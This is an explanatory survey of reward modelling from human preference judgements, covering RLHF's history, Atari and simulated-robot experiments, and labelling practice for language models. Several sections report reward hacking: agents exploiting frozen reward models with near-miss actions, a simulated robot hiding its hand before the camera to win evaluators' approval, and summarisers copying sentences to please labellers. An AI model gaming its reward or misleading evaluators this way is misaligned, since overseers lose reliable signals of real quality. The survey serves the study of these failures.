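# Reward modelling from human preference judgements for aligning generative models

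## What a reward model is and why one is trained

A reward model is a neural network that takes an output, such as a summary, a picture or a stretch of robot movement, and estimates as a single number how much a person would like it. Researchers fit the network to preference judgements, which are people's statements about which of two or more outputs is better. They then use its score to train a second model to produce outputs that score higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first showed it at scale in video games and simulated robots, and it has since spread to models that generate text, images, video and sound.

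Reward modelling exists because people can often tell a good output from a bad one without being able to write a formula for the difference. For example, most readers can say which of two summaries of an article is better. ROUGE, the usual formula for scoring summaries, counts how many short word sequences from a human-written reference summary also appear in the machine's version. If the reference reads "the tenant sued the landlord", a summary that reads "the landlord sued the tenant" contains all the same words but reverses who sued whom. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared ROUGE with human judgement on 2,500 summaries and found that ROUGE could hardly identify the ones people liked.

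Images raise the same difficulty. Someone adjusting a rendering program, which draws a picture from a long list of numerical settings, usually can't say which numbers will give the look they want, but they can say which of two renderings comes closer. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes an early system by Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh that relies on such comparisons. It displays a candidate image, the user ranks it against the earlier ones, and the system fits an objective function to the rankings to choose what to display next.

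### Policies, rewards and scorers

A generative model produces text, images, video or sound, usually in response to a prompt. For a given prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output and then samples one. The model can therefore be called a *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for the rule by which an agent picks its actions.

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces an output, the output receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward outputs more probable. In a video game, the reward can be the game's own score, which is free and immediate. Summaries and pictures have no built-in score. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, call these tasks "defined only by human judgment", and a reward model provides the reward for them. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter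 of a textbook on RLHF, compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers learn the reward function from human preferences, whereas an ordinary environment fixes it in advance.

A reward model's score is an estimate, so researchers distinguish the *proxy reward*, the score that training increases, from the *true reward*, the quality the score is meant to measure.

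### The loop in three steps

Ziegler and colleagues worked with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, in a version with 774 million parameters. They wanted it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Their procedure still serves as a plain template:

1. *Compare outputs.* The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and a person picks the best. Ziegler and colleagues showed four at a time, because reading the prompt takes effort and it pays to get more than one comparison out of it.
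2. *Fit a scorer.* The researchers take a copy of the language model, put a new last layer on it that returns a single number, and adjust it until the outputs people picked tend to score above the ones they passed over. The usual rule for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which converts a difference between two scores into a probability of preference.
3. *Train against the scorer.* The policy writes new outputs, the reward model scores each of them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever scores well.

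The loop can run once, or people can keep judging new outputs as the policy improves while researchers repeatedly refit the reward model.

In step three, the policy has to be kept close to the starting model. The reward model was trained on the starting model's outputs, so its scores are most reliable on similar outputs, and a policy that has moved far from the starting model can get high scores for poor outputs (reward hacking). Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*, and subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy drifts from it. They measure this drift with the *KL divergence*. For each output, they divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference model and take the natural logarithm, then average the results over outputs that the trained policy produces. If the policy is ten times as likely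 as the reference model to write a particular summary, the logarithm for that summary is about 2.3 nats. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical.

Ziegler and colleagues use a penalty for moving away from the reference model to keep some variety in the outputs and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, the human judges looked only at style, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

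### Why people don't give the rewards directly

A reward model is used because training the policy takes more rewards than people can practically supply themselves, though having them do so would be simpler. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, a training run used two million episodes, each a prompt with an output that needed a reward. The reward model was trained on about 5,000 human judgements for the style tasks and 60,000 for summarisation. At an assumed thirty seconds per judgement, which is probably too low for long articles, 60,000 judgements would take 500 hours. Two million would take more than 16,000 hours for a single run, and the training algorithm would be idle for most of that time.

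In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had faced the same obstacle with Atari games and simulated robots. Agents in these settings need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too many for people to judge them all. With a learned reward, the researchers needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

A reward model generalises from a small number of human judgements to score outputs that nobody has looked at, producing a much larger number of training signals. This generalisation reduces the amount of human labelling needed, but it also causes most of the method's problems.

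### Demonstrations and hand-written metrics

The obvious alternative to using a reward model is to have people demonstrate the task, for example by writing good summaries, and train the generative model to imitate them. This needs no scorer or reinforcement learning, but it does need people who can perform the task well. Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and a very non-human shape, which a person can hardly steer by hand. Moreover, even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as its source, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) note in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.

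Summarisation offers some evidence that preference training can produce better outputs than the human-written examples used for imitation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that models trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries outperformed both the human-written reference summaries and much larger models trained by imitation alone. The reference summaries came from Reddit, so the result shows an improvement over ordinary internet writing but is little evidence of how the models compare with professional editors.

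*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses demonstrations less directly, by inferring a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Leike and colleagues raise two difficulties. First, behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward function. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than another. Second, the method assumes that people act out what they want, which is often an inefficient way to communicate it. In their example, someone who wants coffee every morning at eight could say so in one sentence, but would have to make the coffee several days in a row to demonstrate it.

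Hand-written metrics fail in a different way. Leike and colleagues call them poor proxies that produce degenerate solutions when a model optimises them directly. For images, developers have used the Inception score and the Fréchet inception distance to measure the quality of generated pictures. For text, ROUGE and its counterpart for translation, BLEU, take little time or compute, so a policy can train against them without any human answers. But in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, human evaluators rated summaries from a policy optimised against the learned reward above those from a policy optimised against ROUGE.

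A reward model is also a proxy, but it follows human judgement more closely than the old formulas did. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* found a significantly higher correlation. When a reward model goes wrong, developers can also collect more judgements and refit it, which they can't do with ROUGE.

### Learning from approval and preference before 2017

The idea is older than large neural networks. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, proposed that a person could train an agent by watching it and signalling approval or disapproval. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, tested the framework on two tasks. At least a quarter of the trainers could not program. Trainers pressed one key for good and another for bad. A linear model learned to predict the trainer's response to each possible action, and the agent took the action with the highest prediction.

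Human approval sped up early learning when nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way. By the third game, their agents cleared 65.89 lines on average, when the automatic methods in the comparison had cleared five lines or none. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further.

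TAMER used approval signals where later work mostly used comparisons, but the more important difference is that its agent never looks ahead. It maximises the approval it expects right now, on the theory that an attentive trainer has already thought through the consequences of each action. Tracing a later result back to the actions that caused it is called *credit assignment* in reinforcement learning, and TAMER leaves most of that work to the human. Leike and colleagues object that this limits how inventive the agent can be. The objection is reasonable for long tasks, but the limit isn't absolute. Trainers only have to judge the agent's actions well, so the agent can become better at the task than they are. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version of TAMER with deep networks whose agent outperformed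 its trainers when the experimenters had them try the task.

A different group of studies introduced comparisons. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli observed that an expert may recognise a behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. Their system showed the expert two short clips that began from the same situation, and the expert chose the one closer to the desired behaviour. The system inferred the expert's policy directly from these choices, without a reward function. It learned all four of its benchmark tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a bicycle upright. On some tasks, the choice of comparisons made a large difference. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, it took more than 500 random comparisons to match the results of 50 that the system had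 selected for their expected effect on its estimate of the expert's policy.

Akrour and colleagues had swarm robots in mind, where the goal concerns the whole swarm and no one can say what reward an individual robot should get. Their APRIL algorithm is closer to present practice because it learns a scoring function. The agent demonstrates a behaviour, the expert says whether it beats the best one so far, and the agent updates its scoring function and searches for a better policy. The scoring function was linear, a weighted sum of the shares of time the agent spent in various states. On Mountain Car and a simulated problem of dosing a cancer drug, APRIL needed about 15 rankings, each providing one bit of information, to match an inverse reinforcement learning method that had started with an expert's demonstration.

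In both studies, the "expert" was a program that judged by a fixed criterion, such as tumour size plus toxicity at the end of treatment. The policies were also small, with between 12 and about 400 parameters. The studies showed that comparisons carry enough information to learn from, but whether real people would give usable answers about complicated behaviour remained open until 2017, when Christiano and colleagues tested this with human contractors, using deep networks for both the policy and the scorer.

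### Reward modelling as a research direction for alignment

A year later Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, made the technique the basis of a research programme. They defined the agent alignment problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with a user's intentions. They proposed splitting it into two parts, learning what the user wants with a reward model and learning how to achieve it with reinforcement learning.

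Separating the reward model from the policy has practical advantages. Developers can check the reward model against human judgements on its own, so when an agent misbehaves they can investigate whether the reward model or the policy is at fault. They can also switch to a stronger learning algorithm without collecting the judgements again. Users only have to evaluate outcomes, and the learning algorithm works out which actions led to them.

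Leike and colleagues also hoped that if a reward function could include everything a user would object to, a single method would deal with a whole family of safety problems, from harmful side effects to agents that resist being switched off. They give a short proof that a suitable reward function exists if any course of behaviour avoids all these problems. The function rewards only such behaviour, so any policy that is optimal for it will avoid the problems too. The proof is sound but establishes very little, because it gives no reason to think that a network would learn that function from a realistic number of judgements. Leike and colleagues say much the same, and their proposal depends instead on two assumptions.

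One assumption is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". They point out that most humans learn what others want, and that neural networks had already learned fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labelled examples. They concede that networks of the time were easy to fool with specially constructed inputs and did poorly on data unlike their training data, but they think the assumption can still hold. What counts as sufficient accuracy depends on how the model is used. An image classifier is useful if it is right about nearly every photograph, but a reward model that captures nearly everything the user cares about may still fail, because the policy in training searches for high scores and can find behaviour that scores well while neglecting whatever the model left out.

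The other assumption is that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. This would let people train agents to do things they can't do themselves. Reviewing a research paper, for example, usually takes less work than writing it. Leike and colleagues compare this to a problem in computer science, where finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. The analogy makes the assumption look somewhat stronger than it is, because a round trip can be checked mechanically and the accuracy of a summary can't. Leike and colleagues also note that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as giving it, though they think evaluation is easier again once the user also asks for an explanation.

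For tasks that people cannot evaluate unaided, "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" proposes *recursive reward modelling*, in which agents trained on easier tasks help the user judge harder ones. Someone training an agent to write a fantasy novel would not want to read every draft in full. Other agents could help the user judge the drafts by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and reporting on how the characters develop. The paper lists as an open question whether small errors by the assisting agents would grow or shrink from one level to the next.

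Leike and colleagues write that success is not guaranteed and that nobody should read their document as a plan that will achieve alignment if carried out. They restrict the proposal to one agent and one user, and set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow when people disagree.

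## The whole procedure in Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each task already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent during training. They used it to check how well the agent had learned and, in many experiments, to simulate a person's judgements.

The researchers removed clues to the reward from the games and simulations. They blacked out the score in Atari games and also covered the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. Robot simulations often stop when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad, so the researchers replaced these early stops with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons.

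### From clips to rewards

A run begins with an agent that acts at random. The software cuts clips of one to two seconds from its behaviour and shows a person two of them side by side. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, a tie, or "can't tell". The software records a tie as half a vote for each clip and throws away pairs the person couldn't compare.

Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. They then had to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and ignore how the agent had got into its situation, for example how many lives it had left.

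The reward model has to turn these judgements of whole clips into a reward for each time step. It scores every time step and adds up the scores over each clip. The Bradley-Terry model turns the two clips' totals into a predicted preference, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit people's answers. People don't label individual time steps, but the same events appear in many different clips, so the network can learn which events people's choices depend on.

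People also make mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better, and the plain Bradley-Terry model gives such mistakes almost no probability. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time. If the scores imply a probability P that the person prefers the left clip, the adjusted prediction is 0.9P + 0.05. This stays between 5% and 95%, so one mistake can't cause a large change in the scores.

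The agent trains on the predicted reward while the person compares new clips of its behaviour and the reward model is refitted to those comparisons. Because the reward changes while the agent is learning from it, the researchers chose learning algorithms that tolerate such changes.

They also trained an *ensemble*, usually of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the labels, and used the average of their scores as the reward. To choose which pairs to ask about, the software drew ten times as many as it needed, had each model predict the person's answer, and sent the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

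The judges label fastest at the start of training because the agent needs a roughly correct reward before it can learn anything useful. In Atari, they compared 500 pairs from an untrained agent, and the labelling rate then declined, halving over the first five million frames. Labelling continues during training because the reward model also needs labels on situations that only a better player reaches. For the same reason, the Atari reward models trained on only the latest 3,000 labels.

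### Results with human and simulated labels

Much of the evidence comes from simulated labels, where a program always picks the clip with the higher true reward. These labels cost nothing, so the researchers could repeat each experiment several times, but each result with human labels comes from a single run.

On the robot tasks, 700 labels were enough for agents to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. With 1,400 simulated labels, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better *shaped*, meaning that it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success, which makes success easier to find. On one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels clearly beat simulated ones. The judges had instructions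 to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

The Atari results, with 5,500 human labels per game, were more mixed. In Pong and the shooting game BeamRider, even 3,300 simulated labels brought agents to or near the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Breakout and Space Invaders, agents improved a lot but never reached that level. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, agents trained on human labels did better than those trained on the game's own score. An agent driving at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score, whereas the judges favoured any progress towards overtaking. On most games, human labels did about as well as, or somewhat better than, a simulated set 40% smaller.

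The researchers then taught behaviours that had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the backflip it produced was less elegant. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers gave all this feedback themselves, so the examples are weak evidence of how well outsiders would have taught the same behaviours.

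Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for labour, assuming five hours of work at the US minimum wage. They concluded that cutting the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost nearly as much as labour. A public reimplementation, titled *learning from human preferences*, trains Pong on simulated labels in about 13 hours on a 16-core machine without a graphics processor.

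### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of the procedure mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time, again with simulated labels. In one test, they fitted the reward model to the true total reward of each clip instead of to comparisons. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. In Atari, where they had clipped the rewards so that little more than their sign remained, neither version was consistently better.

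In another test on the robot tasks, the researchers replaced clips with single frames, and the reward model would have needed far more comparisons to do as well. Longer clips carried more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. They chose the shortest clip length at which judging time grew in proportion to length.

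One test used only labels collected at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same rally went on indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so a reward model fitted only to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably showed many missed balls and very few points won.

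*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) traces the same failure to errors in the reward model. Once feedback stops, the model has to predict the reward in situations that nobody has judged, and it sometimes overestimates it. The agent then learns to seek out those situations. When labelling continues, the endless rallies appear in the clips and a person can mark them down.

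### Does it help to ask where the models disagree?

Choosing questions by disagreement makes sense because a pair on which all the models agree adds little information, but experiments give the method limited support. Christiano and colleagues call their version a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. In a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) saw no improvement over random choice and dropped the ensemble, which had also slowed down the updates.

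Results on simulated robots have been more favourable. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, includes several ways of choosing questions: at random, by disagreement, and by spreading them widely over the agent's behaviour. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement because it had most reliably produced the best policies among such methods.

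The gain from selecting questions by ensemble disagreement seems to depend on how many answers the ensemble has already been trained on. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) varied the number of random questions asked before the selected ones on a simulated running task. Disagreement beat random choice with 25, 50 or 100 initial questions, but it worked best with 50. This is probably because 25 answers are too few to make the models' disagreement informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without any selection. The comparison used only three runs per setting.

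Choosing questions by uncertainty is still common. All but one of the existing methods that *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used for comparison did this. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) went back to random choice after finding that an uncertainty-based method gave only a modest gain. They had first trained the agent to explore widely, so even randomly chosen pairs covered a broad range of behaviour.

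### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons can't teach an agent about situations it never reaches. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game, the player must make a long series of correct moves before anything good happens, so a beginner's clips look equally bad. Comparisons also convey information slowly. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person provides only a few hundred bits per hour this way.

Their remedy was to start with demonstrations. An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each of nine games, and the agent first learned to imitate this play. Annotators then compared clips of the agent, and training alternated between the agent and the reward model for 50 million steps. The full schedule used 6,800 labels, and reduced schedules used as few as about 1,100. In some runs, the software created extra labels by pairing the agent's early clips with the tester's and marking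 the tester's as better.

With about 1,000 comparisons, combining demonstrations with preference labels beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The clear exception was Private Eye, a detective game, where preference labels severely hurt performance unless the software also generated labels from the demonstrations. Demonstrations were essential in some games, as comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Overall, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

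The table compares the tester's average score with the scores of two agents. Both agents had the demonstrations and used the same learning algorithm, but one learned its reward from simulated labels and the other received the game's own reward at every step.

| Game | Human tester | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
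| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues describe the agent as superhuman in Pong and Enduro, but they compare it with only this one tester, who lost at Pong by eight points on average and whose best Enduro score was 803. The result does show that an agent can play much better than the person it started out copying, which imitation can't achieve. In Enduro, the demonstrations held the agent back, and it scored about 1,600 without them. In most of the other games, the tester remained far ahead.

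Comparisons record which outcome a person prefers, but not by how much. A person who prefers 100 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 11 points to 10, and the model can learn the difference in size only if it happens to see pairs that link the values in between. This caused trouble in Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers. The labels didn't convey how much more it was worth to bring a full load of divers to the surface than to keep shooting. The agent never learned to resurface, though Ibarz and colleagues blame this partly on their removal of episode endings, which left only a small penalty for running out of air.

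### Training a new agent against a frozen reward model

By the end of a successful run, a reward model has been trained on thousands of labels, so it should train an agent better than one that starts untrained. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward model from the best run in each game and training a new agent against it from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept climbing while the game score collapsed. Human error can't explain this, because these reward models came from runs with simulated labels.

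Videos of the agents show what went wrong. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that DeepMind's Victoria Krakovna keeps, describes the three cases. In Hero, the agent fired shots that barely missed a spider. In Montezuma's Revenge, it seemed to start grabbing a key but never took it. In Private Eye, it seemed to be moving to capture a suspect but never captured anyone.

All three are timing errors. The learned reward generally followed the true score well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. In ordinary play, a small timing error is harmless because an agent that reaches for the key usually gets it a moment later. But an agent training against a frozen reward model can learn that reaching for the key is rewarded even if it never gets it.

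When labelling continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw occasional dips in which the score fell while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels. The agents recovered, and reward hacking persisted only when the reward model was frozen. Annotators can close a loophole they didn't foresee if they notice it in the clips and rate those clips lower.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the same failure more systematically on a simulated running robot. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling but kept the number of labels the same. More training made the original agent better, but new agents trained from scratch on its reward model did worse. Most of the better agent's clips showed good running, so the reward model was trained on few examples of the bad running that every new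 agent starts with and has to improve on.

McKinney and colleagues also found that ensembles, besides helping to choose questions, can reduce errors in the learned reward. In a small grid world with two rooms, the original agent mostly stayed in one room, so few of its labels covered the other. A single reward network sometimes assigned a very high reward to places its training data didn't cover, and some new agents went there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks evened out these errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. These environments were very simple, and McKinney and colleagues leave open whether the same cause explains the Atari failures.

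The results weaken one of the advantages that Leike and colleagues claim for reward modelling, that developers can use a more capable agent in the same setup. A reward model that worked for one agent may need new labels before it can train another. McKinney and colleagues go further and argue that if a learned reward only works for the agent it was trained alongside, the method hasn't really learned a reward function. They see it as a way of training one policy, with the reward model as a helpful intermediate step.

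### When annotators try to encourage progress

Human labels worked about as well as simulated ones in most of the nine games, but were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Annotators' mistakes account for part of the gap. They gave the wrong answer in 5% to 10% of cases, which made little difference in most games but was very harmful in Montezuma's Revenge, where informative comparisons are rare.

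The larger problem was that well-meaning annotators also tried to reward steps in the right direction, although Ibarz and colleagues had told them to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring. The agent then sometimes earned more reward by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying does not reduce the game's score, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeats a fruitless behaviour because it earns reward.

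The same tendency to reward progress had helped with the Ant robot and in Enduro. It seems to fail when an agent can earn the reward without making progress. A driver in Enduro who keeps gaining on the car ahead will eventually pass it, but a Pong player can keep hitting easy balls and still lose.

### What made games a kind test

Every diagnosis in these experiments relied on a true score. Without it, the frozen-reward runs would have looked like a success, because their reward curve rose steadily to the end. The researchers also used the score to generate simulated labels, which let them separate the faults of the reward model from the faults of its judges. A simulated robot could also fall over without damaging anything.

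Games also suit human judges because most of what matters happens on the screen within a second or two. Q\*bert was a partial exception, and a robot task was a more serious one. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, and the evaluators approved because it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge. They could do this because someone looking at the scene could see that the hand was empty. Leike and colleagues list tasks where looking doesn't help, such as judging a program in raw machine code, or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects may only appear much later.

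## Collecting preference judgements

With text, researchers have no game score to check their judges against, so a reward model learns the judges' mistakes along with their preferences. Its quality therefore depends heavily on how a team collects the judgements, but few teams publish the details. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of the procedure. Unlike most teams, Ziegler and colleagues described how they gathered labels for their GPT-2 experiments and what went wrong.

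### Pairs, best of four, rankings or ratings

Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers to rate outputs from 1 to 10. A rating can provide more information than a choice between outputs, but two good labellers often used the scale differently, so the team had to rescale their scores. When most scores were 7 or 8, a worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training as labellers got used to the policy's changing outputs. The team therefore switched to asking labellers to choose the best of four outputs.

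Later studies found similar problems with ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality using both ratings and pairwise comparisons. On a five-point scale, one annotator gave the extreme scores 10% of the time and another 81%. Rankings from each annotator's pairwise choices correlated with the group's ranking at 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings, a modest gain. Comparisons don't always save time. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants were more reliable with comparisons but not clearly faster, because they spent much of the ten seconds per judgement reading.

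A choice between two outputs is the easiest judgement to make, but it provides only one comparison. Picking the best of four gives three, since the winner beats each of the others, but it leaves the order of the losers unknown. A full ranking of four gives all six comparisons. According to the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), ranking becomes mentally demanding as the list grows. Lambert describes a common scale that also records the strength of a preference, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers often reduce the answers to a plain choice before training.

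Ratings are still useful, partly because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down requires only one output, so users can give it in passing. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) argues for combining these easily collected ratings with comparisons. Unlike comparisons, ratings can also show that every output is bad.

The format of a judgement can change which output people prefer. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between them. The two formats conflicted in 58% of 500 comparisons. This figure overstates the number of reversals, because it includes pairs that people rated equally but chose between side by side. In some conflicts, annotators did change their criterion, rating the denser response higher but choosing the more accurate one in a direct comparison.

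### Which outputs to compare

Ziegler and colleagues usually drew all four outputs from the same policy, so many were close in quality and hard to rank. Outputs that differ greatly in quality are easier to judge, but comparing them is less informative.

One solution is to look for pairs like those the reward model gets wrong. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested their reward model on pairs that people had checked, then searched a large pool for pairs similar to the ones it misordered, to label next. They did this for eight rounds.

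Lambert adds that the outputs should come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each model has its own writing style. Training the Atari agents required new labels for a similar reason.

### Judges and their instructions

Ziegler and colleagues hired contractors through the company Scale AI. A few trusted labellers learned the task from written instructions and 50 to 100 examples that the researchers had labelled. Scale then collected questions on which several of these labellers agreed, mixed them into the freelancers' work as hidden tests, and removed freelancers who did badly.

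Experts are a better choice when a judgement requires specialist knowledge, but their time is scarce. Lambert reports that buyers have to book labelling for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Judgements from users cost almost nothing, and image services such as Midjourney record which picture a user selects, but users choose for their own reasons and follow no instructions. Good tools can make up for some missing expertise. Liu and colleagues required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but to make the final judgement themselves.

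The instructions for the style tasks were short. Labellers were told to choose the "most positive and happy continuation" in the first task and the most vividly descriptive one in the second. In the first task, they also had to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. People preferred text from the model trained on 5,000 judgements to the original model's text in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 judgements brought no clear improvement.

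The instructions also determined what the policy wrote when a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Its English stayed fluent, but training now rewarded the kind of text labellers had marked lowest, and the policy soon produced only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a run.

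Labellers were told to look for summaries that were useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on their own. Their instructions included a warning against information that wasn't in the source, but did not mention copying. After training with 60,000 judgements, the models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, and 98% of the time on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Labellers still preferred these summaries to the human-written references for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

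Ziegler and colleagues offer two interpretations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The original model sometimes copied, the copied sentences were true, and labellers rewarded them. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying models were accurate in 26 and 29 cases, while models trained to imitate the references were accurate in only 8 and 19.

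In the second interpretation, labellers checked for copying because it is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. Ziegler and colleagues turn to this interpretation because the first doesn't explain why labellers rejected the human-written references. Labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the references, in 97% of cases for Reddit and 89% for news. They even preferred those sentences to the trained models' summaries, though by smaller margins. These results are consistent with labellers using this shortcut, but weak references could also have contributed. OpenAI returned to the task in 2020 with *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which had better control over the labelling.

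### Online, offline or in batches

People give offline labels in one round before the policy trains, and online labels throughout training, by judging the current policy's outputs. Ziegler and colleagues refitted the reward model 19 times in their online runs and paused policy training whenever the labellers fell behind.

For the style tasks, online and offline labels worked equally well. For summaries, labellers preferred the online model's output 64% of the time on Reddit and 65% on news. The size of this advantage is uncertain because training runs vary considerably and repeating them with human labels is expensive.

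Online collection also had serious drawbacks. A bug in the labelling, reward model or policy code stopped the whole system. Labels had to arrive quickly, and by the time Scale identified an unreliable worker, the reward model might already have trained on their answers. Ziegler and colleagues think that poor data quality limited their results and that online collection made the quality worse.

They recommended collecting judgements in batches instead. The team collects judgements on the starting model's outputs, fits a reward model, freezes it and trains the policy. It then collects another batch on the new policy's outputs and repeats the process. This leaves time to check the labels between rounds. Lambert describes a similar schedule in commercial practice, where a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, might bring weekly deliveries for six weeks. Buyers expect to discard more of the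 early batches while they refine the instructions.

### How to read an agreement rate

To measure agreement, Ziegler and colleagues had five labellers answer 5% of the questions, and two of the researchers labelled a sample of these. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The main text reports that researchers agreed with contractors 38% of the time for cheerfulness and 46% for Reddit summaries. An appendix table instead lists those figures as agreement between contractors, and gives 44% and 38% for agreement between researchers and contractors. In both versions, agreement involving contractors is well below agreement between the researchers.

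Agreement rates are hard to interpret without accounting for the agreement that guessing would produce. The usual correction, used in statistics such as Cohen's and Fleiss's *kappa*, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, giving 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With chance agreement at 25%, the researchers' 60% agreement becomes (60 − 25) / (100 − 25), or about 0.47. An agreement of 46% becomes 0.28, and 38% becomes 0.17.

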